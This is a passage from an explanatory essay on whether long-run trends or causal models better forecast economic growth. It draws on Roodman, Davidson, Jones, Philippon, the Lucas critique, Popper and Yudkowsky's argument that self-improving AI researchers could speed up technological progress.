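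Part of Christiano's reason was that a model with separate exponentials for hunting, farming and industry has more parameters than Roodman's, so a good fit to the past is weaker evidence for it. Its prior probability is also spread over more possible parameter values, which leaves less for any particular one. Christiano added that the belief in a few distinct revolutions rests on the same kind of historical guesswork that Garfinkel distrusts. And since 1500, where the data are best, the growth rate has risen over centuries, a pattern that three separate exponentials fit very poorly.

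Garfinkel replied that a transition can take centuries, and that nobody should expect it to look like a sum of exponentials. Part of the early rise may also have been a fluke, because potatoes and corn from the Americas fed a population surge in the Old World. He listed seven ways in which farming economies differed from modern ones. Christiano thought the list weakened the case for a jump, because seven separate causes would produce gradual change unless something made them all change at the same time.

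Simplicity is a good reason to choose between models that fit equally well, but Roodman found in his own test that the simple model didn't fit the nineteenth century. He accepted in the same discussion that accelerations may come in episodes. The one-off transition model fits because it is vague, and a forecaster can't extend it without saying what the transition was. Growth is certainly far faster now than in any farming society. But the existing evidence can't settle whether it sped up before 1500, which removes most of the support for one particular curve.

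Christiano and Garfinkel disagreed less about future growth than about past growth. Christiano summarized the lesson of the long record as "maybe, maybe not", which he still considered a large change from assuming that the future will resemble the recent past. Garfinkel observed that if growth has jumped twice, a natural estimate of the chance that it will jump at least once more is above 50 percent, though he did not say when.

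### Which window to extend

Even with better data, forecasters would still have to decide how much of the record to use. Davidson, who studied for the same grant-maker whether GWP could grow by more than 30 percent a year before 2100, starts from two real trends that lead to incompatible forecasts.

| Record | Pattern | If it continues |
|---|---|---|
| Output per head in the leading economies, past 150 years | About 2 percent growth a year, with no upward trend | A little over four times today's level in 2100 |
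| World output, past 12,000 years | Growth of 0.03 percent in 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent in 1400 and 3 percent soon after 1900 | 30 percent a year by about 2043 in Roodman's model, and infinity soon after |

One series is per head and the other is a total, but population growth of about 1 percent a year is too small to explain the gap, which comes from the range of years used. That range can also influence a forecast without anyone noticing. In the most thorough expert survey that Davidson found, every respondent thought it at least 90 percent likely that growth in output per head would average under 5 percent a year up to 2100. The organizers had shown them growth rates for 1900 to 2000 and nothing earlier.

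Before considering any theory, Davidson would give the short window more weight for the next few decades, because its data are newer and better, and the long window more weight after that. This is sensible if both windows are samples of one process. But the recent record deserves more weight than this because it is long enough to test the curve. If b is 0.55 and the curve reaches infinity in 2047, world growth should have tripled from about 2 percent in 1960 to 6.5 percent in 2019, but nothing like that happened. Anyone who wants to extend the longer curve has to explain why the acceleration stopped and what would start it again.

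### Davidson's reconciliation

Davidson offers one explanation for both trends, based on whether an input is "accumulable", meaning that more output leads to more of it. Machines are accumulable. For most of history people were too, since more food meant more surviving children. More people had more ideas, which raised output, and growth sped up. From about 1880 this loop broke in the richer countries because families had fewer children as incomes rose. Extra output then made people richer and better educated without increasing their number.

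After that, the number of researchers kept rising, but each further 1 percent improvement in technology took more research than the last. The two effects roughly canceled out, so growth was steady. This account is known as semi-endogenous growth theory, and Davidson thinks it is about 75 percent likely to be the right explanation of the modern period. Most competing theories produce steady growth only if some parameter has exactly the right value, and there is no reason why it should.

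The theory supports neither extrapolation as it stands. Population growth is slowing, so the number of researchers should grow more slowly, and output per head should then grow by less than the usual 2 percent. That would change if a technology let rising output increase the supply of labor again. If AI systems could do any job a person can, output could buy more of them, they would produce more ideas, and those ideas would raise output further, as happened when higher output led to larger populations. Davidson puts the chance of 30 percent growth this century above 10 percent. He bases this on a chance of over 30 percent that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time and a chance of over one-third that explosive growth follows. His estimate for AI's arrival dates from 2021 and comes from forecasts about AI, not from the history of output.

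### Would AI restart the acceleration?

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give three arguments that AI able to replace human workers would bring 30 percent growth, and nine that it would not.

Their first argument quantifies the loop by setting output equal to A·K^β, where K includes AI workers as well as machines. Growth accelerates if β plus the returns to research exceeds 1. For the US economy, the returns to research are estimated at 0.32, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find, so β has to be above 0.68. If doubling every factory and worker doubles output, β is 1, well above that threshold.

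The second argument needs no technological progress. At 2023 hardware prices, and assuming that a human brain does 10^15 operations a second, computing equivalent to one worker would cost about $15,000. An economy that invested a fifth of its output could then add digital workers fast enough to grow by 30 percent a year. This result depends heavily on the assumption about the brain. If the brain does ten times as many operations, the same formula requires the economy to invest everything it produces, although Erdil and Besiroglu note that hardware prices have been halving about every two and a half years.

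The third allows for tasks that machines can't take over. If a fraction f of tasks stays with humans and automation makes the rest almost free, output rises by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ), where a more negative ρ means that tasks substitute less easily for one another. With f at 10 percent and ρ at −1, the factor is 100. This rise happens only once, so the growth rate depends on how long automation takes. If it takes more than about 18 years, growth averages less than 30 percent a year.

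Erdil and Besiroglu consider regulation, slow automation, unreliable AI and scarce inputs the most serious objections, but they rate each as unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They also accept the outside-view evidence that growth per head in rich countries stayed at around 2 percent after electricity, cars and computers, which makes explosive growth improbable for a new technology in general. They make an exception for AI because labor is the one major input that investment cannot now increase, so in effect they use a causal argument to remove AI from the reference class.

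The other reply uses the historical record to estimate the chance of another bottleneck. After the farming era, growth sped up by about one and a half orders of magnitude before population growth became a bottleneck. Treating that as a rate of one bottleneck per one and a half orders of magnitude gives a 40 percent chance that another appears before growth speeds up tenfold. The reply then lowers this estimate because energy use could expand about a thousandfold and built-up land nearly a hundredfold. A rate based on one bottleneck is weak evidence either way. The land figure also limits the forecast. An economy growing at 30 percent a year expands a hundredfold in about 18 years, so unless it came to use land more efficiently, the boom would last less than two decades.

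Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do most or all human work, and that a probability under 20 percent would be unreasonably low. They warn against high confidence because they apply growth models far outside the conditions under which they have been tested. The objections are also correlated. If intelligence turns out to be worth less than the models imply, automation will be less profitable and spread more slowly, and governments will find it easier to restrict.

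There is less disagreement about the near term. Davidson saw the economic statistics of 2021 as a reason to doubt explosive growth within about twenty years, and Moll and Imas were just as doubtful about the near term in 2026. According to Davidson, the curve that reaches infinity in 2047 can't settle the timing, because it assumes that the feedback between output and labor is already running. The date of any new acceleration depends on when machines can replace workers across nearly the whole economy, and twelve thousand years of output figures contain no information about that.

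## The case that a steady trend can overrule a theory

Forecasters can use a long trend to test theories, even if they don't plan to extend it. Any theory of what drives a quantity has implications for its past as well as its future. If the causes named in the theory have changed a great deal while the quantity has stayed on its old path, that is evidence against the theory, however detailed its account of the mechanism. Anyone who forecasts from a causal model should therefore first show that the model reproduces the trend so far. In the 1990s the economist Charles Jones tested the two main families of growth models this way, and both failed.

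### Growth stayed flat while research multiplied

Solow's growth model leaves the economist to choose how fast technology improves. Around 1990, Paul Romer, Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, and Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt published "endogenous" growth models, in which technology improves because firms hire researchers in search of profit. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, a short review of this literature, reduces the models to two equations:

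Y = A^σ·W

(dA/dt)/A = δR

Y is output, A is the stock of ideas, W is the number of workers making goods and R is the number of researchers. The constant σ measures how strongly ideas raise output, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The second equation has the same form as Kremer's equation for inventors in the preindustrial world. If the number of researchers doubles, the stock of ideas and output per worker both grow at twice the percentage rate.

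In *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, Jones (1995) imagined an economist in 1929 who fits a straight line to the logarithm of US output per head since 1880 and extends it to 1987. The forecast for 1987 is only about 5 percent too high. Growth averaged 1.81 percent a year up to 1929 and 1.75 percent afterwards.

Between 1950 and the late 1980s, the number of scientists and engineers doing research and development in the United States rose from under 200,000 to almost a million. If growth is proportional to research staff and began at 2 percent a year, it should have reached about 10 percent. It actually averaged 1.91 percent from 1950 to 1987, with no clear upward trend.

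Jones turned the comparison into a general test of theories in which a lasting change in some variable permanently changes the growth rate. If such a theory is right and growth has been steady, then either that variable has had no large and lasting change, or some other variable has canceled its effect.

He also applied the test to the AK models, an older family in which growth depends on the share of output that a country invests. Many rich countries had raised their investment shares after 1950 without growing faster. Jones estimated that permanently raising the share by one percentage point speeds up growth for less than a decade and leaves output per head roughly 1 percent higher. But he thought the evidence against the research models was much stronger, because an AK model can be rescued by anything that cancels a modest rise in investment. Rescuing a research model requires a drag on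 growth that increases exponentially, in step with the number of researchers, which Jones called "intellectually unpleasant".

One possible defense is that ideas cross borders, so American researchers are the wrong group to count. Jones replied that research staff had grown in France, Germany and Japan as well, so any total would also rise steeply. In Japan the number rose from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987, while productivity growth fell.

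The flat trend is less certain than the 5 percent miss suggests. Growth rates vary widely from year to year, and Jones's 95 percent confidence interval for the change between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 runs from a fall of 1.69 percentage points to a rise of 1.88. A doubling of growth is therefore consistent with the data. This uncertainty would seriously weaken a test of a theory that predicted a small acceleration, but these models implied a fivefold one within four decades.

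The trend is also steadiest in the United States. Of 14 other rich countries, six grew significantly faster after the Second World War than before 1930. Jones pointed out that the war had severely affected five of the six, and suggested that they grew quickly because they were rebuilding. This is plausible, but he needed this causal explanation to decide which countries' records to treat as the normal trend.

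### The repair and its rival

Jones did not give up on the idea that growth comes from research. In a companion paper, *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), he kept most of Romer's model and changed the equation for new ideas to

dA/dt = δR·A^φ, with φ below 1

The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect present research. If it is positive, they make new ideas easier to find, and if it is negative, they make them harder to find. The early models assumed that φ was exactly 1. Dividing both sides by A gives

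(dA/dt)/A = δR / A^(1−φ)

Now the growth rate depends on a race between the number of researchers and the level of technology. It stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow at the same rate. In the long run the number of researchers can't grow faster than the population, which grows at rate n, so

long-run growth rate of technology = n/(1−φ)

In the semi-endogenous theory that Davidson favors, research produces growth, but the long-run rate depends on population growth, which comes from outside the model. With population growth of 1 percent a year and φ = 0.5, technology improves by 2 percent a year.

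This small change to the equation greatly alters the forecast. In the early models, a permanent research subsidy would make the economy grow faster forever. In Jones's model, the subsidy speeds up growth for a while, then growth returns to its old rate, leaving income permanently higher. If the population stops growing, growth in income per head eventually falls toward zero.

Other economists accepted the evidence but disliked these conclusions. In *Growth Without Scale Effects*, Alwyn Young assumed that a larger economy produces a wider variety of goods. If the number of products rises in proportion to population, each product has as many researchers as before, so growth doesn't accelerate. In this model, subsidies can raise growth permanently, and income per head can keep growing with a constant population.

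Jones objected that Young's approach requires two parameters to have exact values. If the number of products is L^β, where L is the population, then the number of researchers per product is proportional to L^(1−β), which is constant only when β is exactly 1. The approach also keeps the old assumption that φ is exactly 1. These requirements are a good reason to prefer Jones's version, but a century of steady growth, which was enough to reject the original models, fits both replacements. The two differ in what they predict will happen when the population stops growing.

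### More researchers for the same progress

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked for the rising cost of progress that the semi-endogenous model implies. They studied particular industries, products and firms, using the identity

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

The study's best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors that fit on a chip. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reported that the pattern extends beyond semiconductors. Research productivity in the US economy as a whole has halved about every 13 years, according to a passage from the study that the columnist David Warsh quotes in *The great productivity stagnation*.

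The figure for the whole economy adds little to Jones's original finding, because Bloom and colleagues define research productivity so that it must fall whenever research staff grows and the growth rate doesn't rise. The individual cases are better evidence, since Jones had not chosen φ to fit them.

These results should also worry anyone who extends trends without asking what causes them. Chip density kept to its schedule only because the industry kept hiring. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones 2002) gives a similar explanation for the whole US economy, attributing about 80 percent of recent growth to rising education and a rising share of workers in research. Fewer than a quarter of American adults had finished high school in 1940, compared with more than 80 percent in 1993, and the share of workers in research had tripled since 1950. Jones's theory fits the steady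 trend, but it implies that growth will eventually slow because neither share can rise forever.

### Constant amounts instead of constant percentages

Most growth models, including Jones's, treat steady progress as exponential. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, compared this with progress by a constant amount. He studied total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of labor and capital don't explain. In his additive model, with a yearly gain of b, productivity τ years after date t is

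A(t + τ) = A(t) + bτ

If US productivity in 1947 is set to 1, the additive model adds about 0.025 every year. Growth is then 2.5 percent at first, 1.25 percent after 40 years, when productivity has reached 2, and 1 percent after 60 years. Economists have long tried to explain why productivity growth slowed after the postwar decades. If the additive model is right, there was no slowdown to explain, because the yearly gains stayed the same size.

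The two curves are almost identical at first. After t years of growth at an initial rate b, the gap between them is roughly (bt)²/2. At 2 percent a year, the gap takes ten years to reach 2 percent, which is twice a typical measurement error of 1 percent. Real productivity growth is also irregular, so telling the curves apart takes much longer. Solow's 1957 study used data from 1909 to 1949, and when Philippon compared the two models on those years alone, he found little evidence favoring either. Economists could reasonably adopt the exponential model then, because no trend in the available data could have overruled it.

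With data up to 2019, Philippon could run a stronger test. For each year, he estimated the recent trend from earlier figures only, then forecast productivity 10 and 20 years ahead. For the postwar United States, the additive model's typical error was 4.7 percent of average productivity at 10 years and 6.9 percent at 20, compared with 6.4 and 11.2 percent for the exponential model. To check whether luck could explain the difference, he simulated 5,000 histories in which growth was exponential. The additive model did better by a comparable margin in only about 2 percent of them, or 4 percent of those in which growth slowed. In the actual data, it also forecast better for all 23 countries with figures back to 1890.

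The additive trend has broken too. Philippon extended the series back to 1550 by using British output per head as a rough substitute for productivity, on what he calls "heroic assumptions". He found breaks around 1650, 1830 and 1930. With productivity in 1930 set at 1, the yearly gain was about 0.001 after the first break, 0.005 after the second and 0.042 after the third. A forecaster in 1930 would have expected productivity to be 1.4 times as high by 2020 if they extended the old yearly gains, or 1.5 times if they extended the old percentage rate. It was actually almost five times as high, so foreseeing the break would have mattered far more than choosing the better curve.

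Philippon therefore suggests a mixed model. The yearly gain stays the same in most years, but each year there is at most a 1 percent chance that a technology as important as electricity resets it to a level proportional to current productivity. Like Hanson's growth modes, this model divides history into eras, but growth within each era is additive instead of exponential.

The additive trend is harder to reconcile with the growth in research. Philippon takes his results to imply φ = 0 in Jones's equation, so that each researcher adds a fixed amount to technology however advanced it already is. Five times as many researchers should then have produced yearly gains five times as large. The gains would have stayed constant between 1950 and the late 1980s only if φ were about −2.5. Philippon argues that official research figures capture only a fraction of innovative activity, but he grants that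 his model doesn't necessarily solve the puzzle of falling research productivity.

Both trends are evidence against the early research models, since the growth rate doesn't rise in either. But they give different forecasts. With a constant population, Philippon's exponential model implies that US output will double between 2020 and 2060, while his additive model implies a rise of 59 percent.

### Test near, apply far

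Hanson turned the same standard into general advice in *Test Near, Apply Far*, a 2008 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He wrote it during a debate with Yudkowsky about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. "Far is just the wrong place to try new things," Hanson wrote. He argued that new concepts and mechanisms are easy to invent, so people should first check them where there is plenty of evidence.

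One of Hanson's examples was prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. Companies often asked him whether such markets could forecast the distant future. He thought they could, but advised doubters to first test them, alongside other forecasting methods, on many similar questions that would soon have answers. Similarly, someone who invents a new kind of matter to explain the huge voids in the distant universe should ask where to find or make it nearby. In a later post, *Vet Abstractions*, he said his main criticism of discussions of AI risk was that they used untested concepts.

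In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Yudkowsky replied by asking how anyone could have anticipated human intelligence using only concepts tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some imaginary observers of the earlier Earth might not have had enough evidence to forecast it decently. His rule can therefore fail for events with no close precedent. It may still be good advice on average, because untested theories of unprecedented events are common and most must be wrong.

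A day later, Yudkowsky argued that passing a nearby test often shows very little. His example was a growth theory in which people find new ideas by combining old ones three at a time. A hundred ideas would give 161,700 combinations, far more than anyone could explore, so growth depends on the number of explorers. But any theory in which ideas outnumber the people available to develop them fits the same data, so the data support that assumption but provide no evidence that new ideas come from combining old ones.

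Moore's law raises the same problem. Transistor counts may depend on the passage of time, on rising investment with diminishing returns, or on how much thinking human engineers do. All three explanations fit the past, but they give different forecasts if the engineers become software running on faster chips. Choosing among those forecasts requires a view about what causes the trend.

Yudkowsky is right that a good fit is weak evidence for a theory when many others fit equally well, but a bad fit still counts against a theory. For example, Jones could reject the early growth models without knowing which of their replacements was correct.

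### How far confidence should fall

Bayes' rule shows how much a trend should count against a theory. Suppose a forecaster is 70 percent confident in a theory that implies growth should have sped up by now. The theory leaves a 20 percent chance of the unbroken trend that actually occurred, perhaps because something might have delayed the acceleration. A rival theory, with the other 30 percent, gave the unbroken trend a 90 percent chance. After seeing the trend, the forecaster's confidence in the first theory should be

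(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.14 / 0.41 ≈ 34 percent

If the same chances apply to the next period, the update also lowers the probability that the trend will break, from 59 percent to 34 percent. The theory still affects the forecast, since the rival alone would put the probability at only 10 percent.

A second period of unbroken trend would cut confidence in the theory to about 10 percent if it were independent evidence, but often it isn't. If a single delay explains both periods, the second adds much less evidence than the first, and a forecaster who treats each year on trend as independent evidence will reject the theory too quickly.

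Now suppose the theory predicts a break only under conditions that haven't yet occurred. Until then, it gives the steady trend the same 90 percent chance as the rival does:

(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 70 percent

If two theories both expected a steady trend, the trend gives no reason to favor one over the other, however long it has lasted. In Davidson's account of growth, for example, falling birth rates ended the old acceleration, and only AI that can replace workers would restart it. Davidson would therefore expect steady growth during the twentieth century, so that growth isn't evidence against his forecast of what such AI would do, or evidence for it over a rival that also expected steady growth.

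This exemption would be too easy to claim if a theorist could add the condition after seeing the trend. Suppose the 70 percent in the first calculation had covered two versions of the theory, and that the forecaster had originally considered the conditional version much less likely:

| Theory | Confidence before | Chance of an unbroken trend | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth should already have sped up | 61% | 10% | 15% |
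| Growth speeds up only under a new condition | 9% | 90% | 19% |
| Rival: growth stays steady | 30% | 90% | 66% |

The combined probability of the two versions still falls from 70 to 34 percent. The conditional version becomes more probable, but its probability stays below the 70 percent that the forecaster gave to the theory as a whole. To raise it further, the theorist needs separate evidence for the condition. Davidson can point to falling birth rates, which demographers recorded independently of his theory.

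The rule is to compare how probable each theory made the trend, given how the causes changed while it lasted. The growth rate stayed flat while research staff grew fivefold, which is strong evidence against models in which research staff determines the growth rate. No machine could replace workers across the whole economy in the twentieth century, so the same flat growth rate is almost no evidence about what would follow if one could. The trend might fail under such new conditions, which is the concern raised in the Lucas critique.

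A condition can also be partly met. Davidson considers the objection that no part of the economy has shown explosive growth so far. The strength of this objection depends on how much growth his theory implies when machines can do only some jobs. If automation reached a level at which continued steady growth had a 50 percent chance under the theory and a 90 percent chance under its rival, and growth stayed steady, confidence in the theory should fall from 70 to 56 percent.

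## The case for causal models when the causes are changing

The Lucas critique grew out of the failure of the Phillips curve. The economist William Phillips had observed that inflation tended to be higher when unemployment was lower, as Cochrane (2018) recounts in *Friedman 1968 at 50*. The pattern held in the United States through the 1960s. Economists fitted a line to the data and built it into their forecasting models. Many thought it meant that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting more inflation.

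### Why the Phillips curve moved

The pattern came from a period when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was trying to moderate inflation. According to Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the bank then stopped trying to moderate inflation so that it could push unemployment lower. Employers and workers came to expect continuing inflation, and the curve shifted. By the mid-1970s the country had both high inflation and high unemployment. According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Milton Friedman* (2022), the economists Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had been almost alone in predicting that the correlation would break down.

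In 1976 Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, explained why the models had missed it. In his example, each seller sees the price of their own good but not the general price level. When that price rises unexpectedly, the seller can't tell whether demand for the good has grown, which would make it worth producing more, or whether all prices are going up, which would not. Sellers therefore respond to part of the surprise:

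output above normal = θβ × (inflation − expected inflation)

Here θ is the share of a price surprise that sellers attribute to the particular good they sell, and β is how strongly they respond to that share. More output means less unemployment, so this is a Phillips curve.

Suppose θβ is 0.5 and everyone expects inflation of 2 percent. In a year with 4 percent inflation, output is 1 percent above normal, and in a year with 1 percent inflation, it is half a percent below. An economist who plots many such years will find a stable line relating inflation to output. But if the government aims for 4 percent every year, sellers come to expect 4 percent, and the gain in output is 0.5 × (4 − 4) = 0. If expected inflation later reaches 8 percent and actual inflation is 6 percent, output is 1 percent below normal, even though inflation is three times the rate people originally expected.

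Policy can also change the slope of the line. In Lucas's model

θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

where τ² is the variance of individual prices around the general level and σ² is the variance of the general level around what people expected. If the two are equal, θ is one-half. If erratic policy triples σ², θ falls to one-quarter, because sellers learn that a price surprise usually means inflation. The old slope is then twice too steep.

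The critique applies well beyond inflation. The economists Hall and Jorgenson had estimated how much a tax credit for buying equipment raised investment, assuming firms expected the credit to be permanent. Lucas considered a credit that is absent for five years on average and then available for one. Firms would rush to buy while it lasted, and he calculated that introducing it would raise the capital they wanted by about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied. He expected that modeling delays more realistically would shrink the figure somewhat.

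Lucas thought extrapolation could still work for short-term forecasts. He said his conclusion mattered only occasionally for them, because forecasters already corrected their equations whenever recent predictions ran too high or too low. But he argued that this kind of success provides no evidence about what happens under a different policy. Whenever economists had used the same models that tracked the economy well from quarter to quarter to test the Friedman–Phelps hypothesis, they had rejected it. Similarly, a long run of accurate short-term forecasts from a trend is weak evidence about the trend's future under new conditions.

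He also did not promise that a causal model would always do better. If policy changes without a pattern that people can recognize, people will adjust slowly and irregularly. No economist can then predict the new curve from past data, so a forecaster may know that the curve will move without knowing where.

Some curves also hold for a while after policy changes. In October 1979 the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker turned sharply against inflation. Blanchard, in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, found little evidence that this directly affected the Phillips curve, at least until 1982, but substantial evidence that it affected the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates. Keynesian economists also doubted that the critique explained the 1970s. The critique gives a reason to distrust a fitted curve when policy changes, but only evidence about a particular curve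 can show how far and how fast it moves.

### Popper on trends and laws

The philosopher Karl Popper had made a more general argument in *The Poverty of Historicism*, which he published as a series of articles in 1944 and as a book in 1957. He used "historicism" to mean the belief that history follows laws that we can use to predict its course. He thought historicists, including Marx, had mistaken trends for laws.

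Popper distinguished laws, which cover every case of a given kind, from trends, which describe what happened in one place over one period. He argued that explaining or predicting an event requires both a law and the particular conditions to which it applies. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reproduces his example of a thread that breaks. The law is that thread of this type breaks under any weight above one pound, and the condition is that someone has hung two pounds on it. A record of the thread holding half a pound every day for a year is only a trend, and we could not use it to predict whether the thread would hold two pounds.

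Popper accepted that trends exist and that people can explain them, but he held that each lasts only as long as its conditions do. For example, he thought we should hardly expect the trend Marx described toward the accumulation of means of production to continue in a rapidly shrinking population. He advised anyone who relies on a trend to keep trying to imagine the conditions under which it would disappear. Popper wrote that the historicist fails at this because he "cannot imagine a change in the conditions of change".

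Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper's explanation was that the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, so the conditions for the laws of motion stay in place. Human societies are none of these things, so he thought science could offer only conditional predictions about them, of the form "if X happens, Y will follow".

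His argument has a practical weakness. As Jordan (1963) observes in *Philosophy and Ideology*, a forecaster who knows some of a trend's conditions can never be sure of having considered the rest, and so can't tell how long the trend will last. Since every trend has conditions, the argument alone would count equally against every extrapolation, including the many that turn out well. The argument becomes useful when a forecaster can name a condition the trend has depended on and has a reason to expect that condition to change.

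Popper's best-known example counts against extending a single series, such as the history of world output, but not against using a reference class with many members. He wrote that the most careful observation of one developing caterpillar won't help us to predict that it will turn into a butterfly. That is true of someone who has seen only one caterpillar, but someone who has watched a hundred become butterflies can predict the change without knowing any biology.

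Another of his arguments is a problem for people who forecast from causal models. He held that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge, since anyone who could say today what we will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. A model of technological progress therefore can't predict what the discoveries will be. At best it can relate the pace of discovery to the number, speed or ability of the people making discoveries.

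### Moore's law with faster engineers

In Popper's terms, Moore's law is a trend. In his 2013 paper on the "intelligence explosion", Yudkowsky asks what that trend depends on. The term refers to the mathematician I. J. Good's idea that a machine able to design better machines could set off a rapid series of improvements. Yudkowsky says that part of the disagreement about this idea is over how far to trust measured curves, and he illustrates this with his 2001 conversation with the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

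In one chart, Kurzweil extended Moore's law to predict when $1,000 would buy a computer as powerful as a human brain, then one a thousand times as powerful, and then one a billion times as powerful. Yudkowsky asked whether it made sense to extend a trend recorded with human engineers past the point where there might be minds with a billion times as much computing power. Kurzweil answered that machine superintelligence was what would keep Moore's law going. He also seemed to suggest that making better chips might get harder at the same rate as the machines got smarter, which would leave the schedule unchanged.

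Going from one brain to a billion takes 30 doublings. At the usual 18 months each, that is 45 years in which superhuman designers would improve chips at the same pace as human engineers had. Yudkowsky thought this reversed cause and effect. On his account, chips improve because engineers accumulate knowledge and build better tools, working against some underlying curve of difficulty. Moore's law describes how fast human engineers have moved along that curve. Faster engineers should therefore improve chips faster, unless the difficulty happened to jump just as they arrived.

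To show how much depends on what a forecaster holds constant, Yudkowsky offered an equally naive extrapolation in the other direction. Suppose that researchers always need 18 months of their own working time to double computing speed, and that they themselves run on computers. The first doubling takes 18 calendar months. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next takes 9 months, and the one after that takes 4.5:

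18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months

After 36 months computing speed would be infinite.

He also gave a continuous version. Let y be the amount of time the researchers have experienced, in units chosen so that computing speed is e^y. For human researchers y is just calendar time t, so speed grows exponentially, as Moore's law says. For researchers running on the computers they are improving, experienced time passes at the speed of those computers:

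dy/dt = e^y

The solution is y = −ln(c − t), where c is a constant set by the starting point, and computing speed is then

e^y = 1/(c − t)

which reaches infinity at t = c. With a starting speed of 1 and an initial doubling time of 18 months, c works out at 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. It is shorter than 36 because these researchers benefit from each small improvement at once, instead of waiting for a complete doubling. Writing s for computing speed turns the equation into ds/dt = s², which is hyperbolic growth with b = 1, the same form as Kremer's equation for population.

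Yudkowsky didn't believe either number. He thought real chips would run into physical limits, and that progress might not be even roughly hyperbolic before then. He took seriously only the general conclusion that progress should be substantially faster once researchers can use their results to speed up their own thinking. He argued that if difficulty rose steadily and steeply enough to prevent this, human engineers couldn't have made the exponential progress they did.

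Bloom and colleagues later found that the number of researchers needed per doubling had risen 18-fold since the early 1970s. If there were about 30 doublings in that time, each took roughly 10 percent more effort than the one before. If researchers also double in speed each time, every doubling takes 1.1/2, or 55 percent, as long as the last. The total is then 18/(1 − 0.55), or about 40 months, instead of 36. The measured rise in difficulty is far too slow to cancel the effect of faster researchers.

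The calculation's weak point is its assumption that chip development requires only thinking. Suppose that nine of the 18 months go on building factories and running tests that no amount of thought can shorten. Even infinitely fast designers would then need nine months for each doubling. Progress would be twice as fast as before but still exponential, so it would not become infinite at any finite date. Yudkowsky notes that fast researchers would also need fast tools and sensors. His conclusion that progress would speed up still holds, but the size of the speedup depends almost entirely on how much of the work is thinking, and Moore's law contains no information about that.

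### The curve-projector and the modeller

Yudkowsky wrote the disagreement as a short dialogue between two characters, A and B. A asks why anyone should introduce strange new quantities such as "difficulty" and "knowledge", which nobody has measured. A would rather extend the very regular curve of transistors per chip, which has solid records for each year. A considers the rest speculation and asks how many other supposed underlying curves would give entirely different answers.

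B replies with an extreme case. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and nerve signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. It should therefore be physically possible to run the internal part of thinking at least a million times faster than the brain does. Minds running at that speed would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. B asks whether A still thinks they would need a year and a half to produce their next generation of computer hardware.

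In a year and a half, these minds would do one and a half million years of thinking. If A agrees that this would make any difference, A has accepted that Moore's law depends on how much thinking engineers do as well as on how much time passes, and can no longer defend the curve just by saying it is well measured. But the example doesn't show how much faster chips would improve if designers thought twice or ten times as fast, which is the range a forecaster is likely to need first.

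A's complaint about measurement is partly right, since nobody has a direct record of how hard each generation of chips was to design. But modellers can often measure some of the quantities behind a surface trend, and Yudkowsky's examples from computer chess show why they should try. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with, by Yudkowsky's figures, about a fifth of the computing power. A curve of chess strength by year combines the effects of faster hardware and better programming, so it would mislead anyone predicting what would happen if only one of them continued to improve. Yudkowsky proposed modelling chess strength as a function of computing power and the time engineers had spent on the programs.

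Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to a long list of other growth records, some exponential and some not. One debater may pick the invention of farming as the obvious precedent for self-improving AI, and another the origin of life. Yudkowsky objected that the type of curve a new process follows isn't drawn at random. All the records are true, so a good causal model should reproduce each one under its own conditions.

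This standard is stricter than fitting one trend, and it satisfies part of Hanson's demand in *Test Near, Apply Far* that new concepts first be shown to work on familiar cases. Yudkowsky's own model had not met the standard, and his paper describes meeting it as an open problem.

### The weak inside view

Physicists have sometimes had causal models good enough to predict a break in a trend to the minute. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on December 2, 1942. The team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod six inches at a time, and after each step the neutron level rose and then leveled off. Before the next step, Fermi announced that this time the level would keep rising, whereas someone extending the pattern would have expected it to level off again. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

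Fermi could do this because he knew how many new neutrons each fission would produce on average, and had calculated when that number would pass the point where the reaction sustains itself. Yudkowsky says nobody has comparable knowledge of how hard it is to improve an AI. He therefore uses what he calls the "weak inside view" in *Outside View as Conversation-Halter*, which draws only vague, qualitative conclusions from causal reasoning, without dates or growth rates. His example is the prediction that some AI will eventually improve itself very rapidly on its own, instead of as part of a general speed-up of the world economy.

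Yudkowsky introduced the weak inside view, which predicts only the direction in which a quantity will move, to answer people who cite research on the planning fallacy against any forecast based on causes. He argued that this research has little bearing on such predictions. Much of a planner's error comes from details that a weak inside view leaves out, such as the expected length of each stage.

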